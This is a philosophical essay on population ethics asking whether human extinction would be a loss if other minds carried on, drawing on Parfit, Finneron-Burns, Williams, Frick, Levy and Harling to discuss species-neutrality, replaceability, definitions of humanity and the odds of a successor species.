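# Thought experiments on whether human survival matters if value continues without humans

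## The question, the four cases and the terms

Philosophers who discuss human extinction often assume that nobody comes after us. In a smaller group of thought experiments, humans die out or never appear, but other minds live good lives in the world: a different intelligent species, Neanderthals, visitors from another planet, or beings that humans built. The question is whether such a world lacks anything of value, and if so, what. The cases belong to population ethics and value theory, the branches of moral philosophy that study what makes one possible world better than another. People's reactions vary from case to case. Someone who is untroubled by the thought that another species might have evolved in our place may well object to aliens removing us, though both cases end with a world full of good lives and no humans.

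### Parfit's two wars

Much of the discussion goes back to a comparison at the end of *Reasons and Persons*, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. These outcomes are easy to rank, but it is harder to judge the size of the gaps between them. Parfit expected most people to see the greater gap between peace and the 99% war. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that most lay people do, using a figure of 80% instead of 99%. Parfit himself thought the gap between the 99% war and the total war was very much greater.

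His reason was how much time civilisation could have left. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were compressed into one day, everything so far would take about four tenths of a second. Survivors of the 99% war could rebuild civilisation and continue it for the remaining time, whereas the total war would leave nobody to do so.

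Suppose that value simply adds up and that the survivors recover completely. Let L be the value the world loses if everyone now alive dies, and F the value of all later history. Compared with peace, the 99% war loses 0.99L. The total war loses a further 0.01L + F, which is the larger loss whenever F exceeds 0.98L. Over a billion years, F could be many thousands of times larger than L. F could also be negative, if later lives contain more misery than good, and then the argument fails. Parfit never fully ruled this out. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit's later work says only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

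In a variant of the total war, other minds spread over the Earth afterwards and flourish, and their history has value G. The total war is then worse than the 99% war by 0.01L + F − G. If G equals F, the difference is only 0.01L, the loss from the deaths of the last one per cent.

Parfit's own reasons don't seem to justify adding the rest back. He named two groups who would share his view. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost sum of happiness. The second group cares little for the sum and would mourn what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", which are the sciences, the arts and the slow advance towards a just worldwide community. Other species could in principle be happy, do mathematics and treat one another justly. Yet many people feel that a world where other species did these things and humans were gone would lack more than 0.01L.

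### The four cases

In the evolved-instead case, humans never exist. The primate line that led to us dies out early, and a different intelligent species evolves on Earth. It develops language, farming, mathematics and whatever else a civilisation needs, and its members live about as well as we do.

The Neanderthal case concerns much closer relatives. Neanderthals outlast *Homo sapiens* in prehistory and build a civilisation. In a version set later, they live alongside modern humans, perhaps because somebody has brought them back, and eventually displace us.

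In the benevolent-aliens case, aliens who are wiser than we are and mean well by everyone arrive on Earth. They judge that human prejudices and rivalries endanger peace, and they either try to cure us of them or decide that no cure will work and remove us.

In the handover case, humans choose to have fewer and fewer children, or none, live out their lives in comfort, and leave the world to happier minds. No outside party is involved. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues for a version in which those minds are artificial.

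"Successor" will mean any being, biological or artificial, that takes humanity's place. The word fits the evolved-instead case loosely, because in that case there were no humans to replace.

| Case | Does anyone die early? | Does anyone use force? | Did humans ever exist? | Do the successors descend from us or carry on our culture? | Are they happier than we are? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved-instead | No | No | No | Neither | About the same |
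| Neanderthals outlast us | Perhaps, in prehistory | Perhaps | Yes, but without a civilisation | Neither; they are cousins | About the same |
| Neanderthals displace us later | Depends on the telling | Depends on the telling | Yes | Not descendants, but could take over our culture | Left open |
| Aliens reform us | No | Some pressure at least | Yes | Humans carry on, minus much of their culture | Probably, being better governed |
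| Aliens remove us | Yes, in most tellings | Yes | Yes | Neither | Yes |
| Handover | No | No | Yes | Not biological descendants, but could carry on our culture | Yes |

The evolved-instead case and the removal by aliens differ in four of the five columns, so a person who accepts one and rejects the other has not necessarily contradicted himself. He may object to killing. Scott Alexander's verdict in his essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) follows the force column. He can look kindly on a far future of robots and cyborgs who have their own art, philosophy and political squabbles, with humans left on Earth or extinct. But if an alien fleet were coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources, he would fight it, however advanced and conscious the aliens were. He appeals to the right to life, liberty and property, and says he would accept replacement most readily if it did not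 come by force.

### Species-neutrality, and what would test it

Species-neutrality is the claim that which species a being belongs to makes no difference in itself to how good an outcome is. To put it exactly, describe an outcome as a pair (w, s). The first member, w, covers the lives in the outcome and their quality: how many there are, how long they last, what they contain, how they connect with one another over time. The second, s, is the species living them (where there are several, s records which lives belong to which). Write V for the value of the outcome. Species-neutrality is then

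V(w, s) = V(w, s′) for every w and any s and s′.

V stands for impersonal value, meaning goodness that does not depend on who is judging. A human historian and a Neanderthal historian who both judged V correctly would give it the same figure.

A clean test of species-neutrality changes only the species, s. Suppose someone prefers a human history to a Neanderthal one, but the lives in the two histories also differ, so the preference is V(w, s) > V(w′, s′). Someone who accepts species-neutrality can share this preference. They hold that V(w, s) = V(w, s′), so for them it is equivalent to V(w, s′) > V(w′, s′), a preference for one Neanderthal history over another.

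This matters because any realistic swap also changes w. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, only about 10,000 Neanderthals were alive at any one time. They kept to family groups and were warier of strangers than we are. If they had outcompeted us, the population would probably be far sparser, and it is hard to picture them building cities. Anyone who recoils from a Neanderthal Earth may be recoiling from a few thousand scattered families with no libraries. A fair test has to stipulate that the Neanderthals have libraries, and people may find it hard to keep that stipulation in mind.

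The boundary between w and s is also somewhat loose. If a sense of humour makes lives better, for example, it belongs in w, and any species might have it or lack it. Alexander's worries about artificial successors are mostly of this kind, and so are compatible with species-neutrality: whether they would be conscious, whether they would be distinct individuals, and whether they would care about art and philosophy. But as more traits move into w, s shrinks to ancestry and body plan, and the claim that s is irrelevant starts to look easy to accept. Someone who rejects species-neutrality has to say that a joke, a friendship or a scientific discovery adds more to the world because it was a human's, even though a Neanderthal could have had one exactly like it.

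Species-neutrality is weaker than welfarism, the view that outcomes are good or bad only because of the well-being they contain. A welfarist who counts equal well-being equally has to be species-neutral, but someone can be species-neutral without being a welfarist, for example by thinking that great art has final value (value for its own sake) whichever species makes it.

### Three claims that people run together

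Replaceability is the further claim that the world loses nothing of value when some beings are replaced by others whose lives are at least as good. A third claim is that it is permissible, or even required, to bring about such a replacement. Many arguments move from one of these three claims to the next, but neither step is valid.

In a hypothetical valley, a few thousand people have their own language, their own songs and a half-built cathedral. They have few children and die out peacefully. Strangers whose lives are just as good then move in and use the cathedral's stone for barns. A visitor who thinks the world has lost something denies replaceability, but she does not deny species-neutrality, because everyone in the example is human. She could say the same if Neanderthals in a valley were replaced by other Neanderthals or by modern humans.

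Let w₁ be a history in which one community carries on, and w₂ a history with just as many lives, just as good, in which another community replaces it. Species-neutrality requires that V(w₁, s) = V(w₁, s′) and V(w₂, s) = V(w₂, s′), but it doesn't determine how w₁ compares with w₂. Someone can therefore be completely neutral between species and still hold that V(w₁, s) > V(w₂, s), whatever s is.

The visitor's attitude is called conservatism about existing value. On this view, there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something better could replace it. Humans therefore have a reason to keep humanity going, and Neanderthals would have had the same reason to keep themselves going if they had been able to consider the matter.

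Even if replaceability is true, it does not seem to settle how people may act. Suppose somebody secretly makes all of humanity infertile so that happier minds can inherit the Earth, and the inheritors' lives make up for every disappointment along the way. If replaceability is true, the world is no worse, and it may be better. The act still seems monstrously wrong, because billions of people wanted children and nobody asked them.

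Even if gentle replacement would be better, it does not follow that it is required. Shiller, a committed defender of replacement, rules out force and suicide and imagines humanity dwindling over generations. He thinks replacement would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, but he deliberately leaves open whether it is an obligation. He allows that humans who declined might do nothing wrong, since a right to reproductive autonomy may let people decide for themselves what kind of children to have.

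Another reason to keep them apart is that some reasons are agent-relative, which means they depend on the agent's own relation to someone or something. A father who pulls his own daughter out of a river before a stranger's child need not believe that the universe is better with her in it. People disagree about whether belonging to a species is enough like being a parent for similar reasons to apply. If it is, humans could grant that happier minds would make a better world and still be entitled to reject that world.

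### Better, permissible, regrettable

A person who calls the handover "terrible" could mean that the resulting world would be worse than one with humans in it, that nobody ought to bring the handover about, or that it would be something to grieve over. Any of these can be true without the others. An emigrant who has done well abroad can reasonably miss his village without thinking that he should have stayed or that staying would have made his life better. Similarly, the last humans might have good reason to mourn a handover that improved the world and wronged nobody.

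Only a judgment about which outcome is better bears directly on V, and it counts against species-neutrality only if it survives when w stays fixed. Much of what people say about these cases does not obviously meet that standard. Alexander's essay opens with a quarrel at a 2015 birthday party, where the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. His reply could be a claim about V, but it could equally be a declaration of loyalty, like supporting the home side, in which case it would be a mistake to accuse him of prejudice about the value of outcomes.

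Verdicts about outcomes can themselves be absolute ("good") or comparative ("better"). Émile Torres, a philosopher who works on the ethics of extinction, surveyed philosophers on the subject, and one item stated that a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good. A commenter on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* objected that this could mean good in absolute terms or better than a world with humanity. The distinction matters in replacement cases. A planet of flourishing Neanderthals is surely good, but the question is whether it is better than ours, or as good.

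### Going extinct and being extinct

The process of dying out and the condition that follows it can be bad for different reasons. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls them Going Extinct and Being Extinct, and imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic wiped us out. Both say yes. One is thinking only of the suffering and of some eight billion lives cut short. The other is thinking also of everyone who would now never live, a number that the astronomer Carl Sagan put at 500 trillion if humanity had lasted another ten million years. (That works out at a steady population of five billion, each living for a century.)

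In other work, Torres names the positions. On the equivalence view, the badness of extinction is just the badness of going extinct, so the catastrophe gets worse as the deaths mount and stops getting worse when the last person dies. On the further-loss view, being extinct is bad as well, so the badness rises sharply at the last death, as it does for Parfit. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct is better than carrying on, so for them things improve at the last death, though most of them still condemn mass killing as a way of getting there.

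Many who hold an equivalence view base it on a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. If everyone freely chose to have no children, nobody would exist to be worse off for it. Parfit (2017) considered such principles about outcomes and about acts separately, including the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. He thought them deeply mistaken, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years.

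The classification is easiest to apply to what Torres, in the discussion on Daily Nous, calls terminal extinction, in which the population falls permanently to zero and leaves no successors. None of the four cases is like that, and the three positions have rather different implications when there is someone other than humans.

On an equivalence view, it hardly matters whether humans have successors. The handover is not bad, because it involves no bad process, and it would not be bad even if the world stayed empty afterwards. The evolved-instead case involves no process of human extinction. The alien case is bad, but only because of what the aliens do to the people alive when they land.

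Pro-extinctionists disagree about whether new minds should replace humans. Mogensen quotes the philosopher David Benatar's claim that it would be better if there were no more people, "and indeed no more conscious life". Someone who agrees will see a handover to new minds as repeating the mistake of creating conscious life. But Torres also counts as pro-extinctionist those who want *Homo sapiens* to make way for a superior species, and their whole reason for favouring human extinction is to bring about the new minds.

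The four cases are most useful for examining further-loss views, because the verdicts depend on which loss a person has in mind. If the loss is of happiness, science or justice, flourishing successors make up for it, and G cancels F. If it is the loss of something particular that would have continued, such as a tradition, a project or a lineage, some successors could make up for it and others could not. An heir who reads our books might, but a species that evolved in our absence and has never heard of us could not. If what matters is that the beings are human, no other species can make up for the loss, however well its members live. Only this last view contradicts species-neutrality.

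The question also requires a definition of "human". Under the broad definitions of "humanity" that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord use, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction occurring. Torres notes that two people can both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to preserve our species and the other would welcome its replacement. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns sees no clear agreement on what the word means and argues that whether and how we ought to prevent extinction often depends on its meaning.

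## What counts as humanity surviving

### Cases where humans live on

The simplest definition of humanity is all the living members of *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns starts with it because it is roughly what a dictionary or an ordinary person would say. Biologists use "human" for the whole genus *Homo*, but ours is its only surviving species. On this definition, humanity dies out when the last person dies.

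Finneron-Burns tests the definition on three cases in which people are still alive. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. A total utilitarian, who adds up everybody's well-being, will prefer this to extinction as long as the survivors' lives are worth living. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was. She doubts that people who work to prevent extinction would be satisfied to hear that a few happy people had survived.

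In The Stupid Virus, an infection spreads across the Earth and takes away people's ability to reason. They are still *Homo sapiens* but can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. Parfit's second group, who care about the "ideal goods", would lose everything they wanted from the future, so Finneron-Burns thinks they should not rank this case above extinction. A classical utilitarian might well rank it above extinction, because people who cannot reason may still feel pleasure.

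In the Hell on Earth case, every human life is wretched, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government, and extinction might be a mercy. Finneron-Burns quotes Johann Frick (2017), who argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity has final value, which gives us reason to want it to survive "in a flourishing state" but no reason to want it to continue in misery.

She concludes that humanity has ended in all three cases. But one could also say that humanity still exists and has lost most of what made it worth preserving. When she discusses Frick, she recognizes that flourishing could be part of what humanity is or part of what gives humanity its value, but her cases don't settle which. Suppose the world government in Hell on Earth falls after two hundred years and life becomes good again. If flourishing is part of what humanity is, then humanity went extinct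 and came back, and its new members are the children of people who lived while it did not exist. It seems more natural to say that humanity had two terrible centuries. Someone could reply that only permanent misery counts as extinction, but then whether humanity exists during the tyranny would depend on whether the tyranny later falls.

Frick adds a different kind of case, which Finneron-Burns retells. Humans continue as separate generations, one after another, and each starts from scratch without knowing that any came before it. Frick says that the species survives here but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. The people in this case could still be intelligent and happy. A generation might discover fire and compose songs, but it could not get as far as calculus, and no later generation would sing its songs.

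On this view, humanity lasts while its members come and go. Finneron-Burns compares it to a forest, which survives the death of every tree if enough new ones grow, though nobody can say exactly how many trees make a forest. Ord writes similarly of "our potential". Finneron-Burns remarks that she is forty, can expect to live about forty-three more years and will not sing at the Royal Opera House, yet Ord's "our" includes her.

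In the previous section's notation, these cases all change w (the lives and how they connect) and keep s (the species) the same. They show that human bodies are not enough to make a future valuable. Someone who rejects species-neutrality can agree and still think art and friendship are worth more when humans have them.

### Minds without human bodies

If people value humans for what they can do, humanity could be defined by those abilities alone. Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life" and says he does not mean the biological species. Ord speaks of humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants "humanity" to include them.

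Uploads are an obvious test case for definitions of human survival. Bostrom describes an upload as a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, which then carries out the same processes as the original neurons. If the transfer works, the mind keeps its memories, skills, values and consciousness. Suppose everyone uploads, the last biological bodies die, and the uploads go on doing science, making music and falling in love. Finneron-Burns points out that they might do better than we do, with no diseases, no physical pain and more leisure. Humanity has survived on Bostrom's definition, and also on Ord's if the uploads are moral agents.

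Whether the individual people survive is a separate question. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* draws on Parfit's contrast between the view that personal identity is a further fact beyond anyone's physical and psychological characteristics and the view that it consists only in certain patterns of those characteristics. Someone who holds the first view may suspect that uploading kills the original person and starts a copy. If so, uploading everyone would involve billions of deaths, a difference in w that would be bad whatever species the copies belonged to.

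Bostrom's definition also counts some strange things as humanity. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that a superintelligent machine that killed us all would itself be intelligent life from Earth, so "human extinction" would not have happened. Intelligent descendants of raccoons that evolved long after our deaths would also count, but wise and gentle aliens who settled here and learned our languages would not, because they came from elsewhere. It is hard to see why the planet of origin should matter so much.

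Ord's wording does not count the raccoons as humanity, since we would not have given rise to them. But it then leaves open whether they matter, and *Existential risks are not just about humanity* raises that question about any moral agents we did not give rise to. If Ord cares about humanity because it responds to moral reasons, beings who respond to them just as well seem to matter for the same reason, wherever they came from.

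Part of the difficulty is that these definitions are meant both to establish when humanity has ended and to identify what would be so bad about its ending. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the disappearance of the species from the destruction of humanity's future potential, and classifies biological extinction as an existential catastrophe only on the assumption that the potential would be lost too. Torres's murderous machine shows why this distinction is useful, since "humanity" survives on Bostrom's definition even though more than eight billion people are dead.

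### The joint definition

Finneron-Burns's own proposal combines the two approaches. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity ends if either the bodies or those other features disappear. The table compares her definition with the others.

| Definition of humanity | The Stupid Virus | Hell on Earth | Uploads replace us | We die out; another intelligent species evolves here | We die out; kindly aliens settle here |
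|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All living *Homo sapiens* | Survives | Survives | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Bostrom: intelligent life from Earth | Ends, if nobody can reason | Survives | Survives | Returns after a gap | Ends |
| Ord: humans and any moral agents we give rise to | Survives, without moral agents | Survives | Survives, if uploads are moral agents | Ends | Ends |
| Finneron-Burns: human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |

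Frick's forgetful generations are harder to classify. They have human bodies, they reason, and they may flourish. Whether they have culture depends on whether culture has to pass from one generation to the next. If it does not, humanity survives under the joint definition, which then leaves out the loss that Frick noticed.

Finneron-Burns concludes from her definition that a future in which intelligent life continues without humans is no better than human extinction. She also thinks that people who try to prevent existential catastrophes should focus on preserving human beings, along with their abilities and their flourishing.

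The consequence could mean that humanity, as she defines it, has ended in both cases, which is true but implies nothing about their value. A vineyard is gone whether the owner paves it over or plants apple trees, and one may still prefer the apple trees. The consequence could also mean that the outcome with intelligent life is no better overall than the one without it. If U is a world of flourishing uploads and E is an empty world, the claim is then that V(U) ≤ V(E).

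That is a very strong claim, and the definition doesn't support it. If the uploads were in constant agony, nearly everyone would say that U was worse than E, so the uploads' well-being must matter. It would be odd if it could only make a world worse. Some philosophers do accept such an asymmetry: they think that if a life would be miserable, that is a reason not to create it, but if it would be happy, that is no reason to create it. On that view, though, happy human lives don't make a world better either, so Finneron-Burns would still need some other reason to think a world with humans better than an empty one, and one that doesn't apply to uploads.

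She acknowledges that anyone who puts bodies into the definition, herself included, has to explain what is so special about them.

### Mattering to us

She takes her explanation from the British philosopher Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*. She writes that from the point of view of the cosmos, it would not matter whether humans, robots or some other species had these capacities. It might still matter to us that humans have them, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

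Williams's position is slightly different, because he denies that there is a cosmic point of view at all. He thinks people who feel that human life is absurd because the universe is so large have mistaken the absence of a test of cosmic significance for failing one. He also doubts that it could be "simply better" for one sort of animal to flourish than another. Even if that idea made sense, he says, it is not clear why the animal should be us, and he suggests insects as an alternative.

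Both versions support the claim that we may care more about a human future and act accordingly. Williams describes this as loyalty to one's species and illustrates it with a story about benevolent aliens. But neither version supports a claim about V. Finneron-Burns's version has an objective standpoint from which the species makes no difference, as species-neutrality holds. Williams's version has no such standpoint, so there is no V that the presence of humans could raise, and anyone who agrees with him should not say that a human future is better, full stop.

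A defender of Finneron-Burns might answer that "better" always means better by someone's standards, and that our own are the only ones we have. That may be right, but it would mean that a Neanderthal could rank a Neanderthal future above a human one and be as right as we are, and that neither ranking would be a claim about impersonal value.

Kinship also seems too weak a reason to think that a world of flourishing strangers is no better than an empty one. A man may care far more about his own village's school than about the next village's, but if his burns down, he still cares about the other one.

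Human bodies may not be what matters to us, either. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that it does not matter from an abstract, impersonal perspective when humanity disappears, but that it is reasonable to care about having successors from a local, personal one. He thinks people want someone to think about them and their work after they are gone. An upload who remembers his grandmother could meet that wish, even though a human from one of Frick's forgetful generations could not.

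### Slow change

In the thought experiments so far, humans either die or are copied. They might also evolve into another species. *Homo sapiens* is about 250,000 years old, and before that our ancestors belonged to a different species. Over the next million years, our descendants may well become a different species again, without anyone dying early or noticing a change.

Frozen Evolution's *Pseudoextinction* explains that a species can vanish from the fossil record by gradually changing into another one, in which case it did not truly die out. Palaeontologists call this pseudoextinction. According to Memorial University's *Evolutionary species and chronospecies*, biologists who recognise the connection between an earlier and a later form will assign both to a single evolutionary species, but they may name two if the fossils in between are missing. It would be strange if a great loss of value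 depended on whether those fossils had survived.

Thomas Wells argues in *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* that a species is only a unit we use to sort creatures with compatible bodies. It has no projects and no interest in its own persistence. Humans might evolve into another form over thousands or millions of years, or upload themselves, and he cannot see why it should matter whether creatures physiologically compatible with us still exist afterwards.

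One can also argue step by step that gradual change in our descendants loses no value. Let V₀ be the value of a history in which our descendants stay as we are, and Vₖ the value of one in which they change for k generations and then stop. Each generation differs from its parents no more than we differ from ours, so one more generation of change is no loss, and Vₖ₊₁ ≥ Vₖ for every k. So Vₙ ≥ V₀ for every n, however unlike us the last generation is.

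The logic is valid, but the premise is harder to establish than it looks. When people consider a single step and see no loss, that shows only that any loss is too small for them to notice. If δ is the largest loss they would miss, it follows only that Vₙ ≥ V₀ − nδ. At 25 years per generation, a million years is 40,000 generations, so losing 1/40,000 of the original value in each generation would leave nothing.

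Bostrom imagines evolutionary pressures that leave our descendants extremely numerous and unintelligent, as in The Stupid Virus but without a virus. The change could be so gradual that no parent notices their children are less intelligent. Finneron-Burns presumes that a species descended from ours would have higher capacities because of the way evolution works, but natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, which need not be intelligence. Whether slow change is harmless therefore depends on what our descendants would be like, which we can't infer from the pace of change.

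Suppose our distant descendants belong to a different species but are as clever, kind and happy as we are, or more so. Finneron-Burns expects that most people who study existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in this, and she takes this as a sign that people don't care about preserving the species itself. But if "human bodies" in her definition means the bodies of *Homo sapiens*, humanity has gone extinct, and a planet full of our thriving descendants is no better than an empty one. She could let the phrase cover our descendants as well. Ancestry rather than species would then determine who counts as human, and she would have to explain why our biological descendants count when descendants of our minds, such as uploads, do not.

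### Interbreeding and continuity

In *Would it be bad if humanity were to become extinct?*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, the philosopher Neil Levy compares two ways humanity could end. In one, an asteroid hits the Earth in 300 years. In the other, we meet space-faring aliens and interbreed with them until there are no separate humans left. Levy finds the second far preferable, even if the asteroid kills everyone instantly and painlessly. He concludes that whether our projects continue matters to us much more than whether humanity ends.

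(Williams takes it for granted that humans and extraterrestrials could not merge in this way. If they could, there would be a further puzzle. Biologists often define a species by its members' ability to breed with one another, and by that test the aliens would already belong to ours, though they would share none of our ancestry.)

A commenter on Levy's post offers the simpler explanation that the asteroid is bad for the people it hits, who all have plans and desires, while people would presumably enjoy the interbreeding. Levy replies that he has already removed the suffering. He asks why, if cutting off one person's projects is a harm, cutting off a collective project is not. He thinks there would be some loss even if every individual died ecstatically at a great age.

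The commenter still has a point, because a painless asteroid cuts lives short. The asteroid also leaves nobody behind, so someone might prefer the aliens just because good lives continue. A better test would compare two histories in which nobody dies early and the same number of good lives follow. In one, humans and aliens have children together, and the children grow up with Shakespeare and his alien equivalents. In the other, humans stop having children, and the aliens settle the empty planet and never read what humans wrote. If the second still seems worse, the reason may be that human projects and culture do not continue. In an intermediate case from Levy, alien archaeologists recover our knowledge after we are gone and add it to a galactic conversation. He likes this less than the interbreeding but does not consider it a catastrophe.

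Continuity would also explain the reaction to Frick's generations, where the species carries on and nothing else does. It gives the defender of slow evolution a better argument than the one about small steps. Latin lost its native speakers without ever having a last one, because parents and children always understood one another as the language gradually became Italian, Spanish and others. Dalmatian, a related language of the Adriatic coast, ended when its last known speaker died in 1898. Someone can regret what happened to Dalmatian without feeling the same about Latin, even though a Roman would not understand Italian or Spanish.

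Nothing in this reply conflicts with species-neutrality, since how lives connect over time is part of w.

A gradual change might still leave some people behind. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, considers people who use genetic engineering to turn their descendants into a new species. He counts the two groups as separate species once they can no longer have viable children together, so both would exist for a time. He expects large parts of the population to refuse to take part, and he treats the drawbacks of the transition as an objection to the project. A smooth succession of generations would link the enhanced families to the new species, but the people who refused would have no such link. If the new species eventually displaced them, they would have died out in the ordinary way.

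## A different intelligent species on Earth instead of humans

Suppose the small primates we descend from had died out about forty million years ago. Much later, raccoon-like animals evolved bigger brains and began to talk. By now they have farms, universities and a theory of prime numbers. Their lives go as well as ours, with about as much friendship, boredom and grief.

Many people seem to find nothing wrong with a history in which a different intelligent species evolved on Earth instead of humans. Some would call it a pity for us, but none of us would have existed to mind. This lack of objection can serve as the first step of an argument for species-neutrality.

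### From "no worse" to species-neutrality

The argument needs four premises:

1. If the raccoon people had evolved instead of us and lived equally good lives, the world would have been no worse.
2. If that is so, the fact that our lives are human adds nothing in itself to the value of our history.
3. If being human adds nothing to the value of our history, it adds nothing to the value of any other outcome.
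4. If being human adds nothing, neither does belonging to any other species.

Someone could accept the first premise for a reason that has nothing to do with the raccoon people. On a person-affecting view, their history is no worse than ours because nobody is worse off in it. But the same is true of an Earth where nothing more intelligent than a beetle ever evolved, so it helps to ask about that planet too. Someone who thinks the beetle planet would have been much worse than ours, and the raccoon planet no worse, must think the raccoon people's lives have some value.

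Species-neutrality requires the human history (w, h) and the raccoon history (w, r) to be equally good, but the first premise is only that the raccoon history is no worse, or V(w, r) ≥ V(w, h). A raccoon philosopher who considers a world with humans in her people's place might likewise conclude that it would have been no worse, or V(w, h) ≥ V(w, r). V does not depend on who is judging, so if both judgments are right, the two values are equal.

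That step assumes that the two histories can be ranked. Someone might think that neither is better and that they aren't equal either, as people sometimes say about a life spent on mathematics and a life spent at sea. We can test this by adding a good year to every raccoon person's life. If the histories were equal before, the raccoon history is now better. Someone who still can't rank them never thought they were equal, and since the original histories differed only in species, she is treating species as relevant to value. Her position is odd, but she can accept the first premise and reject species-neutrality without contradicting herself.

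The second premise fails if people unknowingly imagine the raccoon people's lives as better than ours. The story usually doesn't mention world wars, so it is easy to picture a gentler species. Suppose being human is worth five units of value and avoiding world wars is also worth five. The raccoon history is then no worse than ours, even though being human has value. To rule this out, the story has to include wars among the raccoon people comparable to ours.

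The third premise generalises from a single history, but a feature that doesn't matter in one setting can matter in another. Being human is most likely to matter where humans already exist. Someone could say that nothing would have been lost if we had never appeared, but that we should stay now that we are here. That is conservatism about existing value, and the raccoon people could make the same argument for themselves. An opponent needs a setting in which being human adds value but being a raccoon person in exactly the same position would not. It is hard to think of one that would persuade anyone who didn't already reject species-neutrality. The third premise therefore seems fairly safe, although one case can't prove it.

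Hardly anyone will dispute the fourth premise, because few people who think that being human adds no value will say that being a raccoon adds any.

So most of the argument's force comes from the first premise, and people's agreement with it may be stronger evidence than it first appears. People find it hard to regret whatever led to their own existence, which should incline them to favour the history that contains them. If they still call the raccoon history no worse, they do so despite that inclination.

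### A case with no victims

One objection is that nobody would have lost anything if another intelligent species had evolved instead of humans, so this thought experiment can't show that removing existing humans would be harmless.

The world might have been no worse if another intelligent species had evolved instead of humans, but that doesn't show that humans may be replaced now. A couple who conceived a daughter in March would have had a different child if they had waited until April, and the world would probably have been no worse. It doesn't follow that they may exchange their daughter, now six, for another child who would be just as happy. She would lose her home and her parents, and they would lose her. She has claims on them that the April child, who never existed, never had. Humans alive today likewise have lives to lose, and claims against anyone who would take those lives. Nobody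 would have had such claims if humans had never evolved.

None of this counts against species-neutrality, which does not imply that anyone is replaceable or that replacing them is permissible. The case is useful for testing species-neutrality because it has no victims. When someone objects to aliens killing us all, it is hard to tell whether they mind the killing or the absence of humans afterwards, but if another species had evolved instead of humans, nobody would have been killed.

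### A pathogen and an asteroid

In a forward-looking version of the case, humans die out and another intelligent species later evolves on Earth. This version has victims and a long gap with no civilisation, and the second species may never appear.

The notation from Parfit's two wars makes it easy to see what the uncertainty does: L for the loss of everyone now alive, F for later human history and G for the other species' history. If p is the chance that such a species evolves, human extinction has an expected cost of

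L + F − pG.

Someone who accepts species-neutrality, expects the other species to live equally good lives, and ignores the delay can set G = F. The total loss is then L + (1 − p)F. This sum includes only welfare and leaves out any special reason to keep humanity going.

Harling (2020) used this kind of reasoning in *X-risks to all life v. to humans* to compare two disasters. In the first, an engineered pathogen spreads among humans and infects no other species. In the second, an asteroid 15 kilometres across, larger than the one thought to have killed the dinosaurs, kills every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. Harling assumes that each disaster kills 99% of humans and that the rest die out. A reader objected that the remaining 1% would be some 78 million people, more than lived in the Roman Empire, and that they would probably recover. The comparison therefore works better if both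 disasters kill everyone.

The pathogen spares chimpanzees, whose ancestors split from ours only several million years ago. The asteroid kills animals heavier than 25 kilograms, including adult chimpanzees, gorillas and elephants. Crows and most monkeys are light enough to survive. Harling supposes, purely for illustration, a 30% chance that intelligent life evolves again after the pathogen and a 5% chance after the asteroid.

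If F is 1,000 times L, human extinction with no possible successor would be a loss of 1,001L. With Harling's chances, the loss is L + 0.7 × 1,000L = 701L for the pathogen and L + 0.95 × 1,000L = 951L for the asteroid. The asteroid is over a third worse, even though both disasters kill the same number of people.

The chance of each disaster matters too. Harling imagines a 1% chance of the pathogen in the next century and a 0.01% chance of the asteroid. Someone who counts only human extinctions will consider the pathogen 100 times as great a threat. If we count only the cases where no intelligent life follows, the chances are 0.7% and 0.0095%, and the ratio falls to about 74. Harling adds that an artificial intelligence that wiped us out would probably also prevent any equally intelligent species from evolving, which would put p, the chance of such a species evolving, close to zero.

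Delay adds little to the long-run loss. Harling suggests that a new intelligent species might take a million years to appear after the pathogen and 100 million after the asteroid. If complex life has 500 million years left and value accrues evenly over that time, G is 0.998F after the pathogen and 0.8F after the asteroid. The long-run loss from the asteroid rises only from 0.95F to 0.96F, because successors were already unlikely.

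Re-evolution would also have to be nearly certain to reverse Parfit's ranking of the two wars. With F at 1,000L, the gap between the 99% war and the total war is still the larger one unless p exceeds about 0.999. Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote in 2023 that one could reasonably put the chance of another technologically capable species at 90%. He gave the same chance to aliens eventually settling the solar systems that we would have settled, and supposed that their civilisations would be about as valuable as ours. If those chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that nobody replaces us. One per cent of F is 10L, still ten times the value lost when everyone now alive dies.

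### How likely is a second civilisation?

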